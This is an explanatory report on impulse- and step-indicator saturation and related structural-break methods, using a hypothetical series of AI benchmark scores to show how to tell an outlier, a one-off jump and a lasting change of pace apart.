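# Telling a one-off breakthrough from a regime change with indicator saturation

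## Outliers, lasting jumps and changes of pace

Larger AI models, meaning those with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), do better on most tests. When a small model scores far above what its size predicts, a researcher who has planned a year of work around a large model has to decide whether to change the plan. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, making the score meaningless. The developers may have found one good trick that is worth copying but unlikely to produce another such jump. Or small models may have begun to improve faster than before, in which case the plan is already out of date. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle solver with 27 million parameters, put researchers in roughly this position.

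Indicator saturation is a family of statistical methods developed by econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data. It finds the dates when something disturbed a series of measurements and separates temporary disturbances from lasting ones. The analyst starts with a candidate variable for every date and keeps only those the data support.

### A series, its noise and a dummy variable

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one variable in order of time. Suppose a research group tests the newest model of a fixed small size every quarter, on a scale with no upper limit, and the scores are 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and then 58. The scores form the level series. The changes from each score to the next form the growth series, here 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10. Before the surprising score of 58, the mean (average) of the growth series was 2 points a quarter, which is the old pace of progress.

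Real scores never climb so evenly. Statisticians call the irregular part noise, and sigma is the standard deviation of that noise, or roughly how far a typical value lies from the mean or trend. It makes sense to measure a surprise in sigmas. The last gain in the invented series was 8 points larger than usual. If gains typically vary by about 1 point, that is 8 sigma, and chance is not a plausible explanation. If they vary by 4 points, it is only 2 sigma, and chance alone produces a miss that large, up or down, about once in 22 quarters.

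Regression fits a formula, such as a constant plus a trend, to a series by choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the formula and the data. A dummy variable is a column of zeros and ones added to the formula. *Some useful predictors*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, suggests one for forecasting tourist arrivals in Brazil, because the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro distorted that year's figure. The section describes a "spike" variable, which equals 1 in the affected period and 0 elsewhere, and a "step" variable, which equals 0 before an event and 1 from then on. The lecture notes *Intervention Analysis* call these shapes impulse and step, and in indicator saturation they are called impulse and step indicators. A trend indicator stays at 0 up to some date and then rises by 1 each period, which lets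 the slope of the fitted line change at that date.

Each dummy receives a coefficient, the estimated size of the effect. The t-statistic is that coefficient divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample. In the textbook's regression for Australian beer, the fourth quarter is 72.8 megalitres higher than the first, with a standard error of 4.0, so the t-statistic is 18. The same regression has a downward trend of only 0.34 megalitres a quarter, which is small compared with the leftover noise of about 12, but its t-statistic is −5.1 because the effect accumulates over 74 quarters. A change of pace often starts the same way, with an effect that is small in each quarter and becomes clear only after many.

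The significance level is the rate of false alarms the analyst will tolerate, so at 1% an irrelevant dummy still passes the test one time in a hundred. Suppose the group had twelve earlier gains, averaging 2 with a sigma of 1, and now adds an impulse indicator for the quarter with the gain of 10. The coefficient is 8, the standard error is about 1.04, and the t-statistic is 7.7. With so few observations, the critical value at the 1% level is about 3.1, so the indicator passes easily. With a sigma of 4, the t-statistic drops to 1.9 and the indicator fails even at 5%.

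These calculations assume that the noise in one quarter is independent of the noise in the next, but in time series it usually isn't. For this reason, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) warn in *Quasi-Experiments* against using an ordinary t-test to compare the observations before and after an event. They write that estimating the dependence usually takes around 100 observations, though fewer will sometimes do. A quarterly series takes 25 years to reach 100 observations.

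### Four readings of one surprise

When the 58 comes in, at least four explanations are still possible. If it is an anomaly, such as a marking error, the next comparable measurement returns to the old path. A one-off breakthrough is a single large gain that the group keeps, after which progress continues at 2 points a quarter. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates the scores. In a progress series that means a lasting change of pace, and here gains stay at 10 points a quarter. In a temporary surge, gains stay high for a while (three quarters in the table, counting the surprise) and then drop back to 2.

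| Reading | Next four scores | Next four gains | Shape in the level series | Shape in the growth series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 52, 54, 56, 58 | −6, 2, 2, 2 | one impulse | an impulse up, then an impulse down |
| One-off breakthrough | 60, 62, 64, 66 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | a step | one impulse |
| Regime change | 68, 78, 88, 98 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | a bend to a steeper slope | a step |
| Temporary surge | 68, 78, 80, 82 | 10, 10, 2, 2 | a bend upwards, later a bend back | a step that switches off again |

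The last two columns follow from subtraction. A trend indicator that starts to rise in the quarter of the surprise takes the values 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Its quarterly changes are 0, 1, 1, 1, which is a step. The changes of a step such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 are 0, 1, 0, 0, which is an impulse, and the changes of that impulse are 1, −1, 0. Moving from levels to growth therefore turns every bend in the trend into a step, every step into an impulse, and every isolated error into two impulses of opposite sign.

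It helps to chart both levels and growth. A one-off breakthrough raises the level permanently, so a reader who sees scores well above the old path a year later may conclude that the regime has changed. In the growth series, the same event affects only one quarter. But a marking error that inflates one quarter's score produces one large surprise in levels and two in growth, the second of which looks like a collapse.

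The regime change and the temporary surge have the same first two values after the surprise, and a longer surge would match the regime change for longer. Even after a long run of fast quarters, the pace could still fall back.

A one-off gain and a change of pace can also occur together. The scores after 58 might be 62, 66, 70 and 74. Starting with the jump to 58, the gains are then 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4, which is a one-off gain of 6 points on top of a change of pace from 2 to 4. This is probably the more realistic version of a regime change, since the new pace need not equal the size of the first jump.

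### Structural breaks

Social scientists and economists have worked with the same shapes for decades. They use the general term "structural break" for a change, at some date, in the coefficients of the formula that describes a series.

The problem is easiest when the date of the possible change is known. Researchers who study the effect of a law or a price change compare the series before and after it, a design called interrupted time series. Shadish and colleagues illustrate the two most common results with a series that climbs from 2 to 12 in steps of 1. If it continues 10, 11, 12, its level has changed, since the next value should have been 13. If it continues 14, 16, 18, its slope has changed. Their real cases include a change in level at Cincinnati Bell, where calls to local directory assistance dropped immediately and steeply when the company began charging 20 cents per call in March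 1974. They also include a change in slope after Canada reformed its sexual assault law in 1983, when monthly reports to the police, which had been flat apart from seasonal variation, began to climb.

The standard formula for such studies, as set out in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, has four coefficients besides the noise:

score = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D

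Here t is time, T is the date of the interruption, and D is a dummy that equals 0 before it and 1 after. The old trend is b0 + b1·t, and extending it forward gives the path the series would have followed without the interruption. The jump in level is b2 and the change in slope is b3. With T set at the last ordinary quarter of the invented series, a one-off breakthrough has b2 = 8 and b3 = 0, while a regime change has b2 = 0 and b3 = 8. Estimating b3 requires at least two measurements on each side of the interruption, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out, because one point does not determine a slope.

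Two complications from this literature apply to any surprise. Effects can return to the old level gradually over several periods, so an anomaly need not vanish as abruptly as it does in the table. Shadish and colleagues add that effects can arrive late. In November 1989 a United States law put warning labels on alcohol containers. Drinking among pregnant women at a Detroit clinic already appeared to be falling before then, and a study found that the fall sped up slightly from about seven months after the law. Old stock on the shelves explains part of the delay. But more rival explanations fit as the gap grows, which is also a problem for anyone who credits a rise in AI scores to a technique that came out half a year earlier.

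Researchers often don't know how many breaks a series has or when they happened. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, survey methods for this case, which try the possible dates and keep the set that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. They define a series with m breaks as having m + 1 regimes, so any jump in level begins a new regime. This report uses the term more narrowly. A regime change in a progress series means a new pace, so a model family that jumps once and then improves as slowly as before has not had one. The methods in their survey look back over a finished sample, but a researcher with a fresh surprise is at the end of the sample, where breaks are harder to identify.

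Long economic series can contain both lasting jumps and changes of pace. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, treated the crash of 1929 as a one-time change in the level of American economic series and the aftermath of the 1973 oil shock as a change in slope. Kejriwal and Lopez (2011), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, applied the same distinction to output per person in nineteen rich countries from 1870 to 2006. Thirteen had changes in their growth rate. Australia, Denmark and the United States had only jumps in level, Canada had neither, and the results for France and Switzerland were conflicting.

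Kejriwal and Lopez also show how easily an analyst can confuse a jump in level with a change in slope. Many earlier studies tested for both together. In simulated series with a stable slope and one large jump, that joint test indicated instability in a substantial share of cases when shocks to the series were permanent, and longer samples did not help. Kejriwal and Lopez instead test the slope first, while allowing the level to jump, and look for pure jumps only if they find the slope stable.

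Japan shows how a surge in growth can be mistaken for a new era. Its output per person grew by 7.64% a year after the Second World War, more than four times the earlier rate, and by 2.76% a year after 1973. An economist in 1960 would have had good reason to call the postwar growth a regime change. Seen from 2006, it was largely a surge, though growth afterwards stayed above its prewar rate.

The two studies disagree about ordinary shocks. Perron concluded that most American series return to their trend after a disturbance, once he allowed for the break. Kejriwal and Lopez, whose tests allow for breaks under both hypotheses, found no evidence of such a return in any of their countries. If Kejriwal and Lopez are right, the noise in output per person consists of small, lasting gains and losses, and a one-off breakthrough differs from it only in size. The same could be true of AI scores, because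 methods are rarely lost once discovered. Sigma then matters even more, because a lasting gain may be ordinary noise.

### What a wrong reading costs

The invented series shows roughly how large each error is. A group that mistakes an anomaly for a regime change will plan for a score of 98 a year later and find 58. In the meantime it will have moved people and computing time to a recipe that does not work, and probably dropped something that did. Mistaking a temporary surge for a regime change produces a smaller error at first, with a forecast of 98 against an actual score of 82, but the forecast drifts a further 8 points from the truth every quarter until someone corrects it.

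Excessive caution also does harm. A group that dismisses a one-off breakthrough as a fluke stays 8 points behind those who adopted the new method, but the gap does not widen, and the group can close it at any time by adopting the method. Dismissing a regime change is worse. The group expects 58 or 66, its competitors reach 98, and each further quarter on the old plan widens the gap by another 8 points.

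A strict significance level screens out most flukes but delays the day on which a group recognises a real change. The group can use different levels for different decisions. A weak signal is enough to justify repeating the test on a small model, because the group loses only a few days if the score falls back. Cancelling the large model is expensive and hard to reverse, so the group should want much more evidence than one high score before doing it.

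## How impulse and step indicator saturation work

The formula for interrupted time series requires the analyst to supply a date, whereas indicator saturation tries every date. David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, came across the idea in 1999 while studying how much food Americans buy.

### The food competition

Jan Magnus and Mary Morgan invited researchers to analyse the same two datasets, each with a different modelling approach. One dataset covered American demand for food from 1929 to 1989. According to Ericsson (2021), in *Dynamic Econometrics in Action*, a biography of Hendry, most investigators dropped the interwar years and the Second World War as too difficult to model. Castle and Hendry's textbook *Modelling our Changing World* (2019) gives the dropped years as 1929 to 1952. A standard demand model fitted to all the years from 1929 to 1989 implied that people bought more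 food when its price rose.

Hendry entered late. He wanted to reproduce the others' postwar results while using the whole sample, so he fitted the model to all the years and gave each of the early ones its own impulse indicator. Several were highly significant. He then did the reverse, with indicators for the postwar years only, and found a few that were marginally significant. Finally he fitted the model once more with just the indicators that had passed in either round. By Ericsson's account, the ones that survived belonged to a federal food programme in the Great Depression and to the war. (Castle and Hendry mention the food programme and the end of rationing after the war, so the two accounts differ a little on the dates.)

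With those few indicators, one model described the whole period. Most of the discarded years had been usable, and including them made the estimates considerably more precise than those from the postwar years alone, because the data varied so much between 1929 and 1945.

Hendry had also tested a dummy for every year, so he was choosing among more candidate variables than he had observations. Ericsson writes that econometricians had thought this impossible, and that the trick was to consider all the indicators, "just not all of them at once". Hendry and Mizon later returned to food spending with the full method in *Econometric Modelling of Time Series with Outlying Observations*. The simplest version of demand theory again failed to describe the raw data, but the model performed well once it allowed for outliers, breaks and delayed effects.

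### Why the indicators go in by halves

The simplest model of a series of T observations is a constant. Adding one impulse indicator for each date gives T + 1 coefficients to estimate from T observations. Each indicator fits its own observation perfectly, which leaves no residuals for estimating sigma. Without that estimate, the analyst can't compute standard errors or t-statistics, and so learns nothing from the perfect fit.

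A single impulse indicator absorbs everything unusual about its date, so the regression estimates the rest of the model as if that observation were missing. The indicator's coefficient is the gap between the observation and the value the model predicts from the other observations, which is where the coefficient of 8 in the previous section came from.

The same holds for a whole block of indicators. If the analyst enters indicators for the first half of the dates, the constant becomes the mean of the second half, and sigma also comes from the second half alone. Each first-half observation then gets the t-statistic

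t = (observation − mean of the other half) / (s · √(1 + 1/n))

where s is the standard deviation of the other half and n is the number of observations in it. Entering half the indicators therefore amounts to judging one half of the series by the standard of the other.

Impulse-indicator saturation (IIS) in its simplest form, the split-half version, has three steps:

1. Enter the impulse indicators for the first half of the sample and record the ones that are significant at the chosen level.
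2. Remove all of them, enter the indicators for the second half, and again record the significant ones.
3. Put the recorded indicators into one regression and keep those that are still significant.

The third step matters because an indicator can pass an earlier round due to a problem elsewhere in the sample. If the second half contains a large shift, its mean is a poor baseline for the first half, and ordinary first-half observations may look like outliers. Once the joint regression includes indicators for the shift, those observations look ordinary again and their indicators drop out.

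Each indicator that the search keeps by mistake removes one observation from the estimates. At the 1% level, a clean series of 100 observations loses about one this way.

### Nine observations, with and without an outlier

Castle and Hendry illustrate the procedure on nine simulated values, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 6.0 and a variance of 0.33 (sigma is about 0.57). They set the significance level at 5%. In the undisturbed series, the search tries the indicators in two blocks and keeps none, leaving only the constant in the model. Keeping none is unsurprising, because with nine irrelevant indicators at 5%, the search would keep one about half the time.

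Castle and Hendry then lower one observation, at the start of the second half, by 1.0. While the first-half indicators are in the model, the mean and standard deviation are estimated from the second half, including the outlier. On average, the outlier lowers the mean of those four observations by 0.25 and raises their standard deviation from 0.57 to about 0.76. The first-half observations are slightly above this lower mean but well within the wider spread, so none of their indicators is significant. When the second-half indicators replace them, the estimates come from the first half, which has no outlier, and the outlier's indicator is significant. Only that indicator reaches the final step, and it is retained.

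Detecting the outlier in this example took a little luck. An outlier of 1.0 is only 1.7 sigma here. Against five clean observations with a typical spread, its t-statistic would be about 1.6, below the critical value of about 2.8 for so few observations. The search detected it because the first half happened to have a very small variance, as Castle and Hendry point out. If the low observation lay exactly 1.0 below the first-half mean, the standard deviation of that half had to be under about 0.33 for the indicator to be significant. In most other draws from the same distribution, the search would miss an outlier of this size.

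### Step indicators

A shift in the mean moves many observations, and IIS needs a separate impulse for each one. Step-indicator saturation (SIS) uses steps instead. In *Step-indicator Saturation*, Doornik, Hendry and Pretis (2013) define the step indicator for each date as 1 up to and including that date and 0 afterwards. The last indicator equals 1 everywhere and so duplicates the constant, which leaves T − 1 useful steps for a series of T observations. The steps in the previous section ran the other way, from 0 to 1. Doornik and colleagues tried several such forms and found that the choice hardly affects which breaks the search detects.

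The split-half procedure is the same for steps as for impulses, but steps overlap, and each changes value only once. Two different impulse indicators never equal 1 on the same date, whereas in a series of nine observations the steps for dates 4 and 5 agree on eight dates. Because a step changes value only once, a shift that begins and ends inside the sample needs two steps, one to switch it on and one to switch it off. A single outlier in the interior of the sample also needs two, since it is a shift that lasts for one observation.

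Because steps overlap, a search cannot enter half of them and rely on the results. Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2015) show in *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* that, with a full block of steps in the model, the coefficient on each step is the difference between one observation and the next. This difference has twice the variance of a single observation, so a shift of size λ gets a t-statistic of about λ/(√2·sigma). At the 1% level, the shift would have to exceed 3.8 sigma to have an even chance of passing at this stage, however long it lasted.

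The power of SIS comes from deleting steps. The search removes the least significant step, then the next, and each removal merges two neighbouring stretches of the series into one with a common mean. The surviving steps compare averages over longer and longer stretches. If only the correct step is left, it compares the mean of everything before the shift with the mean of everything after, and its t-statistic is about

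t = (λ/sigma) · √(a·b/T)

where a and b are the numbers of observations before and after the shift.

In their last version of the nine-point series, Castle and Hendry lower the mean by 1.0 for the final four observations. By the formula, the correct step has a t-statistic of about (1/0.57) · √(5·4/9), or 2.6, against a critical value of about 2.4. An impulse indicator for any one of those four observations would have a t-statistic of only 1.6, as calculated above for the outlier, against a critical value of 2.8. The step is more likely to be kept because its estimate uses all nine values. The search keeps a single step, so the final model has two means.

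Castle and Hendry put some steps from each half of this series into each block. The shift happened to coincide with the second half, so if they had split the series down the middle, readers might have thought that the method depended on that coincidence. They also show that without the step, the residuals are all positive before the shift and all negative after it, which looks like noise that depends on its own past. An analyst who applied a standard correction for such dependence would be correcting for the wrong problem, because the pattern comes from the omitted shift.

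An example from Castle, Doornik and colleagues shows why the final selection matters even more for steps. The series has 100 observations with a sigma of 1, and its mean drops by 10 for the last 25. In the first round, only steps for dates 1 to 50 are available. None has the right date, but the second half has a lower mean than the first, so the search keeps the step at date 50 as the nearest substitute. In the second round, it finds the step at date 75. When both enter the same regression, the step at date 50 is no longer significant, and the search drops it. The result is the same test an analyst would have run if they had known that there was one shift and when it happened.

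### Running both kinds together

IIS will often detect a large shift, but as a run of impulses with the same sign and similar sizes, which the analyst can then average into one dummy. In the nine-point example, it would need four impulses to cover the shift. These would fit the last four observations perfectly, so those observations would contribute nothing to the estimate of the noise. Each impulse must also pass the test alone, and when the shift is modest, some will fail. An analyst might then see two or three scattered outliers even though the mean had shifted permanently.

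SIS has the opposite weakness because it represents an outlier with two adjacent steps, whose coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign. If the search deletes one step, the other explains very little.

The previous section's four readings of a surprise need different numbers of indicators. The table gives the numbers for the growth series, assuming the event lies in the interior of the sample unless it is still going on.

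| Reading | Shape in the growth series | Impulses needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | one high gain, then one low gain | 2 | 3 |
| One-off breakthrough | one high gain | 1 | 2 |
| Regime change | k high gains, up to the end of the sample | k | 1 |
| Temporary surge | k high gains, then the old pace | k | 2 |

An analyst who doesn't know whether a breakthrough is a one-off or a regime change should include both kinds of indicator in the search, a combination Doornik and colleagues call "super saturation". A series of 100 observations then has 199 candidates. The search tends to select the description that needs fewer significant terms, so a one-off breakthrough should end up as one impulse and a long run of fast quarters as one step. Including both also helps because an outlier left out of the model inflates the estimate of sigma, which can hide a shift elsewhere in the series.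 An omitted shift can hide an outlier in the same way.

This adds more candidates, which raises the chance of a false alarm, so analysts compensate with a stricter significance level. Castle, Doornik and colleagues suggest setting it to one divided by the total number of candidates.

### From two halves to many blocks

The split-half version exists mainly because its properties are easy to derive. Its flaw is that if both halves contain outliers, neither is a clean standard for the other. Ericsson describes the problem with two outliers. If the model includes an indicator for only one, the other raises the error variance and makes the first seem less significant than it is. A search therefore needs enough indicators in the model at the same time to capture all the real outliers.

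The analyst can address this by splitting the candidates into more blocks, such as four or ten, or into unequal ones, and repeating the search with the blocks composed differently, so that the indicators for both outliers share a regression at some point. Each block only has to be smaller than the sample. On a clean series, the number of blocks does not affect how many irrelevant indicators survive, as Hendry, Johansen and Santos showed for impulses in 2008.

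Autometrics, a program that Jurgen Doornik wrote with Hendry's collaboration, does this automatically. It alternates between searching blocks of indicators for candidates to add and deleting those that turn out to be insignificant. It follows several deletion paths, because removing the wrong one of two overlapping steps early on can lead to a worse model. It also runs diagnostic tests on the residuals and may keep an insignificant indicator if one of those tests would fail without it.

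The program grew out of a disagreement over whether a researcher should start with a general model and delete what the data do not support. Hendry had long argued for this approach, but at a conference in 1996 the economist Kevin Hoover told him he doubted it worked. Hoover and his student Stephen Perez then tested it by writing software that imitated researchers who work this way. The approach did much better than Hoover had expected, and Ericsson writes that it exceeded even Hendry's hopes. Hendry and Hans-Martin Krolzig built on this work in a package called PcGets, and Autometrics followed. In 2018, Felix Pretis and colleagues published gets (short for "general to specific"), a package for the free statistical language R that also includes indicator saturation.

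Simpler search methods follow a single path. Stepwise regression adds the variable that helps most, then the next. The lasso shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. Castle, Doornik and colleagues class it as a forward search too, and report that it works well for one step shift but can miss several. In a temporary surge, for example, growth goes up and later comes back down. Either step alone fits the series badly, so a method that adds one variable at a time may never add both.

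The search can also select among indicators and ordinary explanatory variables together. If wages jump in a year when prices also jump, the regression may not need an indicator for that year once it includes prices. An analyst of AI scores could likewise include the computing power used in training, so that indicators would mark only the gains that extra computing power does not explain.

### Older methods as special cases

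Several familiar techniques are indicator saturation with some of the steps left out. Dropping the war years from a sample gives the same estimates as adding an impulse indicator for each of those years and keeping them all without checking their t-statistics. The other entrants in the food competition did roughly this, and they lost the information in the early years that were ordinary. Leaving one suspicious benchmark score out of a trend line is also equivalent to adding an impulse indicator without testing it.

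In recursive estimation, an analyst fits a model to the first few observations, then adds the others one by one and watches whether the coefficients change. This is equivalent to starting with an impulse indicator for every later observation and removing the indicators in date order. Rolling regressions use a window of fixed length, so they also add indicators for the early dates as the window moves past them.

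The Chow test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks whether a model fitted to one period also fits a later one. David Salkever showed in 1976 that an analyst can calculate it by adding an impulse indicator for every date in the later period and testing whether their coefficients are jointly zero. The test therefore uses one block of indicators, whose start the analyst chooses in advance, and gives one result for the whole later period. IIS also covers the earlier period and gives a separate result for each date.

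Ericsson adds that the methods of Andrews and of Bai and Perron, which search for breaks at unknown dates, are also particular ways of doing a saturation search. Casini and Perron survey approaches like Bai and Perron's. SIS differs in practice because, as Castle, Doornik and colleagues stress, it needs no maximum number of shifts and no minimum length for each, so it can place a shift at the very start or end of a sample. That makes it usable on recent data, though allowing very short shifts also makes false detections possible.

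### Indicators with a designed shape

Besides impulses and steps, a search can use trend indicators for changes of slope, or any other pattern the analyst has reason to expect. The best-known case is volcanic eruptions, which cool the climate in much the same way each time. Ash and gas block some sunlight, and temperatures recover as the material leaves the atmosphere. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Accounting for Volcanoes Using Tools of Economics* likens the pattern to a handwritten letter v, with rapid cooling over about a year and a return to the old mean over the next three to four.

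An impulse captures only the coldest year after a volcanic eruption, and a step wrongly represents the cooling as permanent. *Detecting volcanic eruptions in temperature reconstructions by designed break-indicator saturation* (Pretis, Schneider and colleagues, 2016) instead creates a v-shaped indicator for every possible date and searches over the whole set.

An indicator shaped like the expected response can detect an event that single-year impulses miss. Suppose an eruption cools the first year by 2.5 sigma, and the next three years by three quarters, a half and a quarter of that. By a rough calculation, an impulse indicator for the first year has a t-statistic of about 2.5, just short of the 1% critical value of 2.6, and impulses for the other three years have smaller t-statistics. One indicator with the same shape as the cooling combines all four years and reaches a t-statistic of about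 3.4.

Pretis and colleagues report that the search estimates the date and size of a break without bias. It also detects eruptions in a series of Northern Hemisphere temperatures without prior knowledge of when they happened or how large they were, although the researchers did specify the shape of the break. They also propose the method for forecasting, because once an eruption has begun to cool the air, they can use the known shape to predict the recovery.

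The year after, Schneider and colleagues (2017) applied the method to summer temperatures over the past thousand years, reconstructed from tree-ring density. According to He and colleagues (2026), they found 14 cooling events that followed large eruptions and estimated an average cooling of 0.60 °C for the ten major ones. The dates agree well with traces of eruptions in polar ice cores from both hemispheres. Because ice cores are a separate archive, this agreement is better evidence for the method than a simulation in which researchers insert the breaks themselves.

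Designed indicators work well for eruptions because many eruptions have occurred and the physics is known. Faster progress in AI has no such standard profile. An analyst could design an indicator for a surge of, say, three quarters, but would have to choose that length without knowing how long surges usually last. The search can also find only the shapes included as candidates. If these are all v-shapes, every event it finds will appear temporary, including a permanent drop that a v happens to fit for the first year or two. To tell whether an effect faded or lasted, the analyst needs lasting steps among the candidates and enough later observations.

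## False alarms and missed shifts in theory and simulation

A search that tests every date can find breaks in a series that has none, but the analyst can choose the expected number of false alarms beforehand. With T observations and a significance level of alpha, about alpha times T irrelevant impulse indicators survive. For 100 observations, that is about five at the 5% level. Setting alpha to 1/T, or 1% in this case, reduces the average to one.

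Searching over 100 impulse indicators does not create 2^100 separate chances of a false alarm, even though there are 2^100 possible models and some must fit the noise very well. Each indicator covers a different observation, so in a clean series an indicator passes only if its own observation happens to be extreme, and it hardly matters which other indicators are in the model.

In *Automatic selection of indicators in a fully saturated regression* (2008), Santos, Hendry and Johansen worked out the theory for a series that varies randomly around a constant mean. They also simulated 10,000 clean series of 100 observations. The search kept 4.99% of the indicators at the 5% level, 2.50% at the 2.5% level and 1.01% at the 1% level. These percentages are what econometricians call the gauge, the share of irrelevant indicators that the search keeps, while potency is the share of relevant indicators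 that it keeps.

### One false alarm on average

Even with an average of one false alarm, there is a good chance of getting two or three. The table gives rough figures for 100 observations with normal noise, treating the tests as independent. The last two columns show how a stricter significance level lowers the chance of detecting a single real outlier.

| Significance level | False alarms expected in a clean series | Chance of at least one | Chance of keeping a 3-sigma outlier | Chance of keeping a 4-sigma outlier |
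|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99% | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 64% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 35% | 73% |

At the recommended 1% significance level, a search over 100 observations with no breaks still finds at least one "break" nearly two times in three, so finding one is almost no evidence of a real break. The size of the t-statistic matters much more. Chance would produce an indicator that just passes, with a t-statistic of about 2.7, somewhere in the series, but it would be very unlikely to produce one at 6.

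The rule alpha = 1/T also sets a loose significance level in short series. For 20 quarterly scores it gives 5%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is again about 64%. A 1% level lowers that chance to about 18%, which is probably worth the loss of potency.

False alarms reduce precision slightly more than dropping the same number of observations at random would, because the search removes the most extreme values. Santos and colleagues derive a formula by which searching a clean series at 1% raises the variance of the estimated mean by about 8%, and so its standard error by about 4%. The search also makes the noise look smaller than it is. In their simulations with 100 observations, the estimated noise variance averaged 0.91 after the search and 0.99 without it, against a true value of 1. Later t-statistics will therefore be about 4% too large unless the analyst corrects for this.

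### What the proofs assume

The 2008 proof covers only a constant mean and requires independent noise with a symmetric distribution and tails thin enough for the eighth moment (the average of the eighth power) to be finite. *An analysis of the indicator saturation estimator as a robust regression estimator* (Johansen and Nielsen, 2008) extended the theory to regressions with explanatory variables, to series that depend on their own past and to series with trends. It also gave some results for series in which the effects of shocks never fade.

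They did this by recognising IIS as a case of the one-step Huber-skip estimator, which statisticians already knew. To compute that estimator, the analyst makes a preliminary fit, drops every observation whose residual exceeds a cut-off, and refits the model. IIS differs only in its preliminary fit, which comes from the other half of the sample. Their version allows asymmetric noise if the analyst sets the upper and lower cut-offs separately to suit the distribution.

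Johansen and Nielsen's theory still requires that the analyst know the shape of the noise distribution and that the model be correct apart from the indicators. They also state that they have no results for series that contain outliers, so the theory covers false alarms but not potency.

The pair's *Asymptotic theory of outlier detection algorithms for linear time series regression models* (2016) derives how much the gauge, the share of false alarms, varies from sample to sample. One of its two results is a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used for counts of rare events. If one false alarm is expected, a Poisson distribution gives a 37% chance of none, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more.

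Simulations suggest that IIS keeps its false-alarm rate close to the chosen level when noise depends on its own past, if the model includes the previous value. In *Saturation in Autoregressive Models*, Santos and Hendry (2006) generated series in which each value carried over between 10% and 90% of the one before. With 100 observations and a 1% level, the false-alarm rate was between 1.1% and 1.2% across this range. If the analyst leaves the dependence out, the model is misspecified, and neither the proofs nor these simulations apply.

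### False alarms among steps

Step indicators overlap, so the argument that each indicator affects only its own observation does not carry over directly. *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* tested the gauge on 1,000 simulated clean series of 100 observations. The search kept 1.3% of the steps at the 1% level, 5.6% at 5% and 0.18% at 0.1%, slightly more than the nominal levels. Part of the excess comes from chance outliers, which each need two steps to capture.

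A full theory came ten years later. In *Asymptotic Properties of the Gauge and Power of Step-Indicator Saturation*, Nielsen and Qian (2025) treat a false alarm as an unusually large difference between two neighbouring observations, since that difference is a step's coefficient before any steps are deleted. They prove that the share of false alarms converges to the chosen level as the sample grows, whether the explanatory variables are stable, trending or wandering, so the analyst can set the cut-off without knowing which kind they are. The noise need not be symmetric, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric.

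The number of false steps varies more than the number of false impulses, because one extreme observation distorts two neighbouring differences. In Nielsen and Qian's simulations with 100 observations and a 1% level, the number of false steps averaged about one, with a standard deviation of about 1.3.

They also found a bias that does not shrink with more data. It arises when the model includes the previous value of the series and the analyst keeps the significance level at 5% however long the sample becomes. False steps then split the series into pieces of about 20 observations, and the model estimates a separate mean for each piece. Short pieces bias the estimated dependence on the past, and extra observations only add more short pieces. The bias was much smaller at 1% than at 10%. Nielsen and Qian recommend 1% for 100 observations. For longer series, they recommend fixing the expected number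 of false alarms, so that the level becomes stricter as the sample grows.

### How often the search finds a real step

The strength of a test at a known date is its expected t-statistic, which the previous section's formula gives as the jump in sigmas times √(a·b/T), with a of the T observations before the shift and b after it. The test has an even chance of detecting the shift when its strength equals the critical value, about 2.6 at the 1% level. A 2-sigma shift that divides 100 observations into 35 and 65 has a strength of 9.5, so the test would practically never miss it. A half-sigma shift in the middle has a strength of only 2.5, so the chance of detecting it is slightly less than even. In a series of 20, even a 1-sigma shift in the middle has a strength of 2.2 against a critical value of about 2.9, and a test at the right date would miss it about three times in four.

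An analyst who has to search for the date does worse. Castle, Doornik and colleagues put shifts into series of 100 observations and, testing at the 1% level, counted how often each method kept the step with exactly the right date. The table covers shifts lasting 5 to 35 observations.

| Method | Shift of 2 sigma | Shift of 4 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the true date, known in advance | 98–100% | 100% |
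| Split-half search, judging a whole block of steps at once | 12–16% | 59–63% |
| Split-half search, deleting the weakest step each time | 50–57% | 92–93% |
| Multi-path search with Autometrics | 55–58% | 92–95% |

The difference between the second and third rows is the contribution of deleting steps one by one. With this deletion, an analyst who doesn't know the date of a 4-sigma shift loses only a few percentage points. For a 2-sigma shift, the loss appears to be more than 40 points.

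Most of that loss comes from misdating the shifts. The potency in the table barely changes between shifts of 5 and 35 observations, although the strength given by the formula rises steeply with length, so the team also counted steps close to the right date. In a set of 2-sigma shifts lasting 4 to 20 observations, the multi-path search kept the exact step 55% to 59% of the time, a step within one period of the right date 76% to 83% of the time, and one within three periods 89% to 93% of the time. With a 4-sigma shift, potency was close to 100% within one period.

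Shifts are often misdated because only the observations next to a shift help to date it. Data collected years later make no difference. After a 2-sigma shift, noise pushes the first observation back by more than 1 sigma 16% of the time. That observation then lies closer to the old mean than to the new one, and the data fit better with the shift one period later. The same can happen to the last observation before the shift, so even a perfect search would misdate a 2-sigma shift at least three times in ten.

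In one simulated series the mean changed by 2 sigma at observation 21, and the search chose a step two periods late. The residuals for the two observations in between were unremarkable, and the chosen step was more significant than the true one. Anyone attributing a shift to a particular event should therefore allow a margin of a few periods, at least when the shift is only about 2 sigma.

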